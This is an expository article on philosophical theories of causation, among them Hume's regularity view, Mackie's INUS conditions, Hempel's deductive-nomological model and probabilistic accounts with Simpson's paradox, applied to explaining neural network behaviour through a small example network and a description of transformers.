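# Causality in philosophy and in the explanation of machine behaviour

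## What causal claims say and how a trained network works

Causality, or causation, is the relation between a cause and the effect it helps bring about. People rely on it when they prescribe a drug, investigate a crash or assign blame. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what this relation is. Their candidates include regular succession, raised probability, what would have happened without the cause, physical processes, and what happens when someone intervenes to change something. A few have doubted that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) quotes Bertrand Russell, who in 1912 called causation "a relic of a bygone age".

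Since about 2013, computer scientists have faced the same questions about artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their abilities from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They want to know what causes a given network to behave as it does. Often its owners cannot say why it gave a particular answer, even though they can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

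### Causes, correlations and explanations

"The drought caused the famine" is a claim of token causation, which relates one particular event to another. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim of type causation, which relates kinds of events. A type claim can be true even when the matching token claim is false. Drowsy driving causes crashes, but a burst tyre may have caused a particular drowsy driver's crash.

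"How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" relates two variables, the amount of water and the plant's height, rather than two events. A variable is something that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the relation between variables "influence". A claim of influence isn't a description of what happened, so it can be true of a plant that nobody has watered yet. Claims of influence, too, can be particular (about this plant) or general (about plants).

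Variables help when the apparent cause is something that did not happen. Suppose Anna goes on holiday and her plant dies of thirst. Her failure to water it looks like the cause, but a failure is not obviously an event, and some philosophers, including David Armstrong, deny that omissions can be causes. Treating the amount of water as a variable avoids much of this dispute, because zero is one of its possible values. This is useful for neural networks, where many parts output zero much of the time.

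They also require a speaker to state the contrast. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, Susan steals a bike from a shop whose security catches every thief, and the police arrest her. Her stealing the bike rather than buying it caused the arrest, but her stealing the bike rather than the canoe next to it did not, since the police would have come either way. What Susan does to the bike is one variable and what she steals is another, and only the first made a difference. The question "Why did the network answer 'cat'?" is ambiguous in the same way until someone adds "rather than 'dog'" or "rather than nothing at all".

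Correlation is a weaker relation than causation. Two variables correlate when their values tend to go together, so that learning one helps in guessing the other. Emphysema and lung cancer would correlate even if emphysema did not cause cancer, because smoking causes both. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Correlation also runs equally in both directions, while causation does not. Watering a plant makes it grow, but its growth does not cause the watering.

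Explaining an outcome takes more than predicting it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt the view that an explanation identifies what made a difference to the outcome, lets us answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions, and gives us some control over such outcomes, at least in principle. A gardener who attributes a plant's stunted growth to lack of water can estimate how much taller it would have grown with more, and can water more next summer. A correlation alone between water and height would justify neither. This account belongs to the interventionist family of theories, which has rivals, but it fits networks well because researchers can change a network's conditions and observe the result.

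### How a network computes and how it learns

A neural network is made of many simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The units form layers. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers in between are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers, or vector, that a layer produces.

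A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero if not:

ReLU(n) = max(0, n)

ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. If a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −3, the weighted sum is (0.5 × 2) + (−3 × 1) = −2, and the unit's activation is 0. The kink at zero makes ReLU nonlinear. Without a nonlinear function between layers, any stack of them would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and extra layers would add nothing.

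A useful network gets its weights from training rather than having them set by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual method. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, each paired with the desired output. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this process, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

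Gradient descent is the rule for the nudging. Let f(w) measure the network's error as a function of its weights w. The gradient of f is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. The course handout *CS 188, Fall 2020, Note 10* (2020) defines the update as subtracting the gradient, scaled by a step size α, from the current weights:

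w ← w − α∇f(w)

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is w times its input. If the input is 1 and the desired output is 3, the squared error is (w − 3)². When w is 2, the error is 1 and the gradient is 2(w − 3) = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2, and the error drops to 0.64. Gradient descent updates all the weights of a large network in this way at once.

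The builders therefore choose the layout, the examples, the measure of error and the update rule, but not the method the finished network uses to solve its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes a text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a model might have from 12 to 96 or more layers.

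The layers do not replace the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does two additions to the stream h at each token:

h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (output of the feedforward block)

At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. A part in the third layer can affect the fortieth layer directly, since its contribution stays in the sum unless a later part cancels it. The network has a great many overlapping routes from input to output.

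An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It computes three vectors from the stream at each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a given token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including it, which yields one score per token. After some scaling, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there were only two tokens to choose from, with scores of 2 and 0, the weights would come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the tokens' values using these weights, and a final matrix converts the result to the right length for adding to the stream. (These attention weights are computed afresh for every text. The weights that training sets are the entries of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and of that final matrix.)

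Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At "it", a head might give large weights to "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to, and so bring information about both into the stream at that word. The original transformer had eight heads in parallel in each layer. The feedforward block, also called an MLP, is a small network of ordinary units that works on each token's stream separately. In the original design, it had 2,048 hidden units.

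A component is any part of a network that someone singles out for study, such as a unit, a head or a layer. These parts may not be the causes of the network's behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, partly because single units and single heads often respond to several unrelated things.

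### A complete record that explains little

For any network and any input, a computer can print the full calculation, including every weight, product and sum that leads to the output. Although this record is complete, it is useless as an explanation for most purposes.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code that students can understand, but has millions of weights after training. The two had access to every weight and elementary operation and could compute any internal quantity they liked, yet they reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Geiger and colleagues cite a long line of philosophers and psychologists who anticipated a similar problem for brains, arguing that even with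 unlimited power to record and alter neural activity, most of the work of explaining thought would remain. Researchers now have that power over artificial networks, limited only by the cost of computing.

Someone who has the complete network and wants to know why it answered "cat" has all the facts but no way of choosing among them. On the view above, explanation means answering questions about what would have happened under other conditions, and they can answer any such question by changing a number and running the network again. But each run answers only one question. The print-out does not show which of its million lines made a difference to the answer, and the only way to learn from it how the network will respond to the next input is to compute the response.

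So a good explanation has to leave things out, and people disagree about how much it can. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, an essay from 2022, sets a modest requirement that some description of a network be more compressed than a list of all its weights and activity values. Lillicrap and Kording were less hopeful. They observe that three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and that a network that plays Go or recognises thousands of objects has absorbed information about a complicated world that may have no short summary. They also reject a popular comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. They advise studying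 the learning rule, which is short, rather than what it produces.

That argument is stronger against a summary of everything a network can do than against an explanation of one thing it did. The knowledge in a Go player may be incompressible as a whole, but the reason for a single move might still be brief. Not everyone requires an explanation to be brief, either. A long one could meet the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, for whom understanding a network's decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

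Examining the recorded activations more closely does not solve the problem either. Every activation in a network depends, directly or indirectly, on the same input, so many of them rise and fall together. Only some of these correlations reflect how the network produced the output.

### The example network

A network with five units after its input is small enough to check by hand and already has this trouble in it. Call it the example network. Its input x is either 0 or 1, and its equations are:

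- First layer: a = x and b = x
- Second layer: d = a and c = ReLU(x − a)
- Output: y = d + c

No training went into it; the weights are 1, −1 and 0 by stipulation. Unit c takes the input x directly as well as through a, much as a late layer of a transformer can draw on the starting vector that is still in the residual stream. These are the values that the equations give when the network runs normally:

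| Input x | a | b | d | c | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x = 1, unit c computes ReLU(1 − 1) = ReLU(0) = 0, and y = 1 + 0 = 1. The network copies its input to its output.

Two of its units are included to mislead a reader who looks only at the table. Unit b has the same column as a, but b affects nothing, because no equation has b on its right-hand side. Unit c has a column of zeros, but it is a backup for a. It computes the amount by which a falls short of x, which is zero in normal operation.

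## Causes as regularities, from Hume to Hempel

Someone who sees only the table of the example network knows which values go together, but not which units produce which. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that everyone is in roughly this position about nature. We repeatedly see one thing follow another, but never see what ties them together. According to regularity theories of causation, which start from this idea, an effect regularly follows its cause, and there is no hidden power or tie behind the regularity.

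### Hume's argument

Hume believed that every simple idea copies something a person has sensed or felt, which he called an impression. So to find out what people mean when they say that a cause *must* bring about its effect, he looked for the impression behind the "must". He began with billiard balls in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a chapter of his 1748 book. When one ball strikes another and the second moves, an observer sees one motion follow the other but no force passing between them. If the force were visible, someone who had never watched a collision could work out the result just by looking at the first ball, but nobody can.

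Hume denied that we feel the power in ourselves when we decide to move an arm. He pointed out that a man whose arm has just become paralysed still tries to move it, and is as conscious of commanding it as a healthy man is. Since he has the same feeling without the power, the feeling cannot be a perception of the power. Anatomical facts also support his view, because the will moves an arm through nerves and muscles that most people know nothing about, and someone who perceived the power directly would know what it acted on.

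Hume argued that we get the idea of necessity from seeing repeated cases. A collision today adds nothing to a collision a year ago, so a long series of them puts nothing new into the balls. But the observer comes to expect the second ball to move as soon as the first one hits it. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, the earlier version of the argument, from 1739, Hume concluded that this felt expectation is the impression he was looking for: "necessity is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects".

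Hume then gave two definitions of a cause. In 1739, he first defined it as an object that comes before another and is next to it in space and time, where all objects like the first come before and are next to objects like the second. The other definition keeps the time order and closeness but replaces the regularity with a habit of thought: the idea of one object leads the mind to form the idea of the other. The 1748 definitions are similar but omit closeness. In 1748 he also added, as if paraphrasing, that without the first object the second would never have existed. This is a different claim, and David Lewis built a theory on it two centuries later.

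The two definitions do not seem to cover the same cases. A regularity that nobody has noticed fits only the first, and a superstitious gambler's expectations may fit only the second. Scholars have long argued about this and about what Hume finally believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* sorts the readings into reductionist, sceptical and realist.

Reductionists take Hume to mean that causation between objects is nothing more than regular succession. His definitions seem to support this reading, but he complained that they drew on things "extraneous and foreign" to the cause.

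The sceptical reading relies on Hume's argument about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Every such step assumes that nature will go on as before. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because there is no contradiction in nature changing, and any argument from experience already relies on it. On this reading, nobody is justified in believing any causal claim that goes beyond memory and the senses. The reading fits poorly with Hume's own practice, since he used causal reasoning throughout his philosophy and attributed it to an instinct that serves us well.

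Realists such as Galen Strawson hold that Hume believed in real causal powers and was describing only the limits of what we can know about causes. Their best evidence is a passage in the Treatise (1739) where Hume is "ready to allow" that objects may have qualities "with which we are utterly unacquainted". But he adds that it matters little if we call these qualities powers. He allows for them without asserting that they exist, which is closer to agnosticism than to realism.

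Immanuel Kant said that Hume had woken him from a "dogmatic slumber". He agreed with Hume that we never perceive necessity, but denied that our idea of it comes from habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) gives his example of a stone in the sun. "Whenever the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm" describes a sequence of perceptions, while "The sun warms the stone" adds that the warmth had to follow, for anyone, at any time. Kant thought that the mind supplies the concept of cause before all experience, and that without it we could not experience an objective world. In a passage reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, he compares a house with a ship. A person can look at the parts of a house in any order, but can see the positions of a ship drifting downstream in only one order. Kant held that the drifting counts as a real event only if a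 rule fixes that order.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Kant's argument works, and even about what the argument is. If it does work, it shows that every event has some cause, under some law. It does not show which of two earlier events is the cause when both precede the effect with equal regularity, and Kant accepted that people have to learn particular laws from experience.

### Regularities that are not causes

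Without its psychology, Hume's first definition gives a testable theory. An event c causes an event e if c is close to e in space and time, c comes first, and events of c's type are always followed by events of e's type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) raises three problems for it.

The regularity theory does not say which resemblances make two events the same type, and everything resembles everything else in some respect. Some causes also act only once. A giant meteor wiped out the dinosaurs, but no regularity connects meteors with the extinction of dinosaurs, and it is odd to think that what happens on other planets could decide what happened on this one. The worst problem is that one event can regularly follow another without being caused by it, as sunrise follows the crowing of the cock.

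Unit b of the example network is another case. The input fixes both a and b, so whenever b is 1, the output is 1 shortly afterwards. Closeness doesn't rule out b, since b is in the same layer as a. So if the regularity theory counts a as a cause of the output, it must also count b, even though no equation uses b.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill tried to improve the theory in two ways. He held that the cause, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that suffice for the effect, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would prevent it. He also required the regularity to be a law of nature, and he took laws to be the most general regularities, from which the rest follow. Frank Ramsey and Lewis later made this more exact by defining a law as a generalisation that belongs to the best system of truths about the world, meaning the one that most successfully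 combines simplicity with information. The generalisation that cocks crow before sunrise would not belong to such a system. But simplicity depends partly on how people like to organise their knowledge, so what counts as a cause may depend on that as well.

Mill also described how to look for causes. His method of agreement is to collect cases where the effect occurred and look for the one circumstance they share. If three guests fall ill after a dinner and oysters are the only food they all ate, the investigator suspects the oysters. The method of difference compares a case where the effect occurred with one where it did not. If the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Agreement is the weaker method, because the guests may share something that nobody thought to ask about, and because the same illness can have several causes.

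*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) corrects Hume on repetition with the example of a strip of litmus paper that turns red when dipped in a liquid. This is a simple use of the method of difference, with the paper before dipping as the comparison. Dipping more strips helps because an unnoticed change is less and less likely to occur at the right moment every time. But the repetition counts as evidence only because each single dipping already looks like a case of causation. On this view, most of the evidence comes from the careful comparison.

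### Russell's objection from physics

In 1912, Bertrand Russell argued that causation was a relic and that Mill's laws of cause and effect had no place in a mature science. He reasoned that for "same cause, same effect" to hold without exception, the description of the cause has to include everything that could interfere. A description that full will hardly ever fit a second occasion, which makes the principle useless. Russell also argued that physicists do not use the principle. The theory of gravitation relates the masses, positions and accelerations of bodies with a formula that does not distinguish causes from effects, and an astronomer can use it to calculate past positions from future ones as easily as the reverse.

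Mackie was not writing about Russell, but his paper contains a reply. Causal claims can be about quantities, he argued, as well as about whether something happens. If a quantity P varies when A varies and every other relevant factor stays fixed, then A is at least a partial cause of P. A formula is then a precise statement of how an effect depends on its causes. A pendulum of length l has the period

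T = 2π√(l/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2 seconds per swing, and one four metres long takes about 4. Mackie also pointed out that almost every report of an experiment includes a causal claim, namely that doing one thing produced another. Physicists who test the pendulum formula have to say that they changed the length and that the period changed as a result.

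This answers the charge that science can do without causes, but not Russell's point about direction. One can solve the equation for the length l as easily as for the period T, and it does not show that people change the period by changing the length and never the other way round.

### Mackie's short circuit

Mill's "whole set of conditions" is a long way from how people talk. After a house fire, experts report that a short circuit caused it. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor do they mean that it was sufficient, because nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler overhead. Mackie asked what they do mean, and his answer was an INUS condition. The letters stand for the following:

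- **I**nsufficient: the short circuit could not start the fire alone.
- **N**ecessary: within the group of conditions that did start it (short circuit, inflammable material, no sprinkler), the others would not have been enough without the short circuit.
- **U**nnecessary: the house could have caught fire without that group.
- **S**ufficient: the group together guaranteed the fire.

So the short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. To state this formally, let A be the short circuit, X the rest of its group, Y the list of all the other groups that would start a fire, and P the fire. A is an INUS condition of P if

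(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. When the experts say that A caused P, they are also claiming that A and X were both present, and that none of the other groups was.

The experts can be sure that something in the house completed the group without knowing the full formula, even if the fire was unlike any other. That eases the problem of causes that act only once. Mackie also explained why nobody blames the fire on oxygen. A causal question has a background, which he called the causal field, and nothing in that background can be the answer. The cause of influenza in people in general is a virus. But if the question is why only some people exposed to the virus fall ill, the virus is part of the field and the answer has to be something else. The theft of the bike rather than the canoe raised the same issue about contrast.

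The theory still fails to tell causes from regular companions, and Mackie later worked out the failure himself, on an example adapted from Russell. The hooters of Manchester's factories sound at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. Take three facts together:

1. The Manchester hooters sound.
2. Nothing other than its being five o'clock could have set them off.
3. In London, everything is in place for the workers to leave at five.

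The first two imply that it is five o'clock, and together with the third they guarantee that the Londoners leave. None of the three is redundant. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' going home and so, according to the theory, a cause of it.

The INUS account also fails to explain the direction of causation. If the short circuit is an INUS condition of the fire, the fire is usually an INUS condition of the short circuit too, because a fire, together with the absence of every other way for it to start, guarantees that there was a short circuit. Mackie conceded this. In 1974 he suggested, as a first approximation, that a cause is something an agent could in principle use to prevent the effect. This correctly rules out the Manchester hooters as a cause of workers leaving in London, since silencing the hooters would not keep anyone there at work. But preventing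 something is a way of causing it not to happen, so the suggestion presupposes causation. Mackie did not think that his final account of direction succeeded either.

### Explanation as derivation from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim turned regularities into a theory of explanation in 1948. They belonged to logical empiricism, a movement that distrusted metaphysics and wanted to replace talk of powers with talk of laws and logic. In their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "to do with laws"), to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular conditions. For example:

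- Law: all copper expands when heated.
- Conditions: this rod is copper, and someone heated it.
- Conclusion: this rod expanded.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model requires premises that are true and testable, include at least one law, and logically entail the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that the conditions in such an argument "may be said jointly to 'cause'" the event, a claim they hedged with "may" and with quotation marks around "cause". The model is attractive because anyone can check a proposed explanation by checking the logic and the facts. It also makes explanation much the same as prediction, since the argument about the rod could equally have been used to predict the expansion.

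The standard counterexample is the barometer and the storm. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply. The law and the reading then entail the storm, and the argument meets all four conditions, but the reading does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

A defender could reply that the generalisation is no law, because barometers break. The Manchester hooters show why this doesn't rescue the model. Add to the premises that nothing except the air pressure moved the needle and that the other conditions for a storm were in place, and the exceptions disappear while the reading remains a working part of the argument. What the barometer shows, then, is that true laws and earlier conditions can guarantee an event without those conditions including its cause. A common cause is enough to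 create the guarantee. (Philosophers who define causes by probabilities have to deal with common causes too.)

The flagpole and its shadow have nothing to do with common causes. Let the pole be h metres high, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow on level ground is

s = h / tan θ

A 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long when the sun is at 30 degrees. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the law about light entail and explain the length of the shadow. But the length of the shadow, the angle and the same law also entail the pole's height. This second argument meets every condition too, yet it does not explain the height, because the pole is 10 metres high only because somebody built it that way. Explanation runs in one direction, although derivation often runs in both. The two arguments use the same law and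 the same three quantities, so no stricter test of what counts as a law could accept one and reject the other.

In 1965 Hempel proposed that causal explanations require laws of succession, which say what follows what in time. Laws of coexistence, which relate quantities at the same moment, do not yield causal explanations. His example of a law of coexistence was the pendulum formula. The proposal gives the wrong answer for the flagpole. If the rule about shadows is a law of coexistence, the proposal rules out the good explanation, of the shadow's length by the flagpole's height, along with the bad one, of the height by the shadow. Hempel also saw that laws of succession can be used to derive earlier events from later ones. An astronomer can derive an ancient eclipse from the present positions of the sun and moon, but those positions did not cause it. Requiring the conditions to come before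 the event excludes the eclipse case but not the barometer, which falls before the storm arrives without causing it.

### Recent repairs

For some decades most philosophers thought these cases refuted the regularity theory. Newer versions do better, mainly by removing redundant regularities. In 2001 Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed listing every group of conditions that suffices for an effect, then striking out any group the list can do without. In the London example, the list includes "it is five o'clock and everything is in place" and the group with the Manchester hooters. The hooters group can be struck out because the list still covers every case without it. The five o'clock group has to stay, because a fault might also set off the hooters at five. The hooters group would then fail, since its second condition would be false, but the Londoners would leave anyway. Michael Baumgartner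 developed the idea into a full theory.

The method requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes. In the example network, only the input turns on a or b, so a and b always have the same value and striking out cannot separate them.

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther instead define causation in terms of inference. On their account, c causes e, relative to a set of beliefs, when three conditions hold. First, the beliefs include that both events happened. Second, c came before e. Third, if one suspends judgement about both events and then supposes c, one can infer e. No step of this inference may reason from a later event to an earlier one or use a law that follows from more fundamental laws one accepts.

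They illustrate this with lightning. Thunder regularly follows a flash, but the electrical discharge produces both. Using the laws of electricity, optics and sound, we can reason forward from the discharge to both the flash and the thunder. To get from the flash to the thunder, we must either reason back to the discharge or use the rule "thunder follows flashes", which the more basic laws already imply. The account allows neither, so the flash is not a cause of the thunder, and the barometer is ruled out as a cause for the same reason.

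So does unit b, if the network's equations serve as the basic laws. If a is 1, then d is 1, and c = ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for either input, so y = 1 + 0 = 1. Every step goes forward through the network. From b, we can reach the output only by going back to the input x and then forward again. The calculation gives the right answer, but it requires the equations. To someone who has only the table, "when a is 1, y is 1" and "when b is 1, y is 1" look equally basic.

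Several objections remain. The theory takes the direction of causation from the direction of time, so in its basic form it rules out causes that come after their effects, and its supporters can't explain the direction of time by causation. Ruling out backward causation may not be a serious problem, as there is no evidence that it occurs. The reference to beliefs is more of a problem, because causes presumably operated before anyone believed anything, and Andreas and Günther have not settled how causation relative to beliefs is related to causation in the world. The meteor example also remains difficult, because a real derivation of the dinosaurs' extinction would need an enormous number of laws and conditions that nobody can list.

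The most serious difficulty concerns reduction, the original aim of explaining causation in non-causal terms. In *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, Andreas and Günther present a theory that they mean to be reductive and that covers many cases, including omissions. They have since argued that this theory, like Baumgartner's, can either be reductive or apply to the cases philosophers commonly discuss, but not both. They responded with a version that gives up the reduction and starts from law-like statements resembling the equations of a causal model. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they nevertheless conclude that counterfactual theories no longer have a clear advantage over regularity theories. That conclusion should be treated with some care, since they have proposed a regularity theory themselves.

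## Correlation, probability and common causes

Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. If causes always had to produce their effects, smoking could only be part of the cause, along with genes, exposures and accidents that nobody can list in full. Physics suggests that a complete list may not even exist. Quantum mechanics gives a probability that a carbon-14 nucleus will decay this year, and nothing about the nucleus determines whether it will. In the second half of the twentieth century, many philosophers therefore stopped requiring that causes always produce their effects, and tried to define causes as events that make their effects more likely.

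### Raising the probability

Write P(E | C) for the probability of E given that C happens. The simplest probabilistic theory holds that C causes E when

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C)

Smoking passes this test despite the exceptions. The test also rules out some regularities that have no exceptions. Salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, but so does other salt, so the hex does not change the probability of dissolving.

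If one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. Suppose that 20 of 200 smokers get lung cancer (10%) and 8 of 800 non-smokers do (1%). Then cancer also raises the probability of smoking, because 20 of the 28 people with cancer smoke (71%), but only 180 of the 972 people without it do (19%). The falling barometer is still a problem too, because storms are more likely after the mercury drops, even though the drop doesn't cause them.

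The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach dealt with the barometer in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. He said that C screens off A from B when, once we know C, A tells us nothing more about B:

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

Air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. If the pressure has dropped but a broken barometer doesn't show it, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer were working. Reichenbach proposed a general rule, the common cause principle. If A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event C causes both. C makes each more likely, and both C and its absence screen off A from B.

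His own example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on it. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others, independently of the other actor. So each is ill on 17% of nights:

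0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17

If the illnesses had nothing to do with each other, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%, of nights. In fact both are ill on 7.3%:

0.64 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.073

The food accounts for the whole excess, but it was not necessarily bad on any particular night when both were ill. The probability that it was is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. The principle therefore lets us infer a type of cause from a correlation, but the token cause remains uncertain.

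Reichenbach, and independently the American philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1970, defined C as a cause of E if C comes before E, C raises the probability of E, and no event earlier than C or simultaneous with it screens off C from E. The definition leaves out later events because the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect also screen off one from the other. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then among people with equally tarred lungs the smokers are at no extra risk, yet smoking is still a cause.

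Nancy Cartwright objected to the common cause principle with an imaginary factory. Its process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical. Given that the process ran, the two products appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 that independence would require, so their common cause does not screen them off from each other. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has ever found such a factory. His reply works if the principle is a generalisation about our world, but not if it is supposed to be part of what "cause" means. Entangled particles in quantum mechanics are harder to dismiss, since measurements on them correlate over distances that rule out influence between them, and no local common cause screens off the correlation. The principle therefore has exceptions, though they are unlikely to arise in medicine.

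### The kidney-stone table

Both Reichenbach and Suppes assumed that a cause at least raises the overall probability of its effect. Medical records show why this is unsafe. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, and a third treatment using shock waves, counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 millimetres, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small cut in the skin, succeeded in 83% of another 350. Dividing the patients by the size of their stones gives this:

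| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery with both small and large stones, but worse overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. *Confounding*, a post on the study, explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Large stones are also harder to treat, so stone size is a confounder.

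To correct for it, one can ask how each operation would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) weights the success rates by these shares:

- Open surgery: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83
- Keyhole surgery: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

The two rates have changed places. If a hospital had read only the last column of the table and given everyone keyhole surgery, it would have expected 83% success and got about 78%. (The advantage of open surgery may owe something to luck, especially for large stones, where only 80 patients had the keyhole operation.)

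Sometimes the pooled column is the one to trust. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial of two drugs, A in the top row and B in the bottom row, with a coin toss deciding who got which. Instead of small and large stones, the columns record whether a patient had low or high blood pressure a month later. Drug B brought 270 of 350 patients to low blood pressure and drug A only 87, and patients with low blood pressure recovered more often. Lowering blood pressure is one of the ways drug B works, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure leaves out that benefit. The pooled column includes it and correctly shows that B is the better drug.

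The counts are unchanged. The important difference is that stone size came before the treatment and influenced it, while blood pressure came afterwards as a result of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) makes the general point that an intermediate step could produce any data that a confounder could, so we need to know how the data were produced before deciding whether to divide them.

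Even someone who knows this much may have missed another factor, such as the availability of an experienced surgeon. That may have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and dividing the table by it could reverse the answer again. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows how to construct reversals with any number of factors. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained one in simulations by Pavlides and Perlman. But that figure may not hold for hospital records, because doctors do not choose treatments at random.

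### Cartwright's repair

Cartwright in 1979 and Brian Skyrms in 1980 saw that such reversals undermine the definition that Reichenbach and Suppes had given. Kistler, in *Metaphysics of Causation* (2024), describes a study of thyroid disease in which smokers were more likely than non-smokers to be alive twenty years later. Age was the confounder, and smokers were less likely to have survived in six of the seven age groups. The overall probability of dying was lower among smokers in that sample, so the definition would not count smoking as a cause of death.

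Cartwright's solution was to compare like with like. C causes E if and only if

P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B)

for every background context B. A background context states, for each of the other causes of E, whether it is present or absent. It leaves out causes of E that C itself brings about, such as the tar in a smoker's lungs, for the same reason that one should not divide the drug trial by blood pressure.

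This handles the kidney stone example, but the word "causes" now appears on both sides of the definition. We must already know the other causes of E, and which of them C produces, before we can find out whether C causes E. Cartwright accepted this, and philosophers often sum it up in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Most of them now think that probabilities alone can't define causation, although Wolfgang Spohn disagrees. The definition can still help someone who knows some causes and wants to discover more.

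"Every background context" is a demanding condition. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. On Cartwright's definition, the discovery of a single such gene would mean that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Dupré suggested taking an average over the contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C and B) × P(B)

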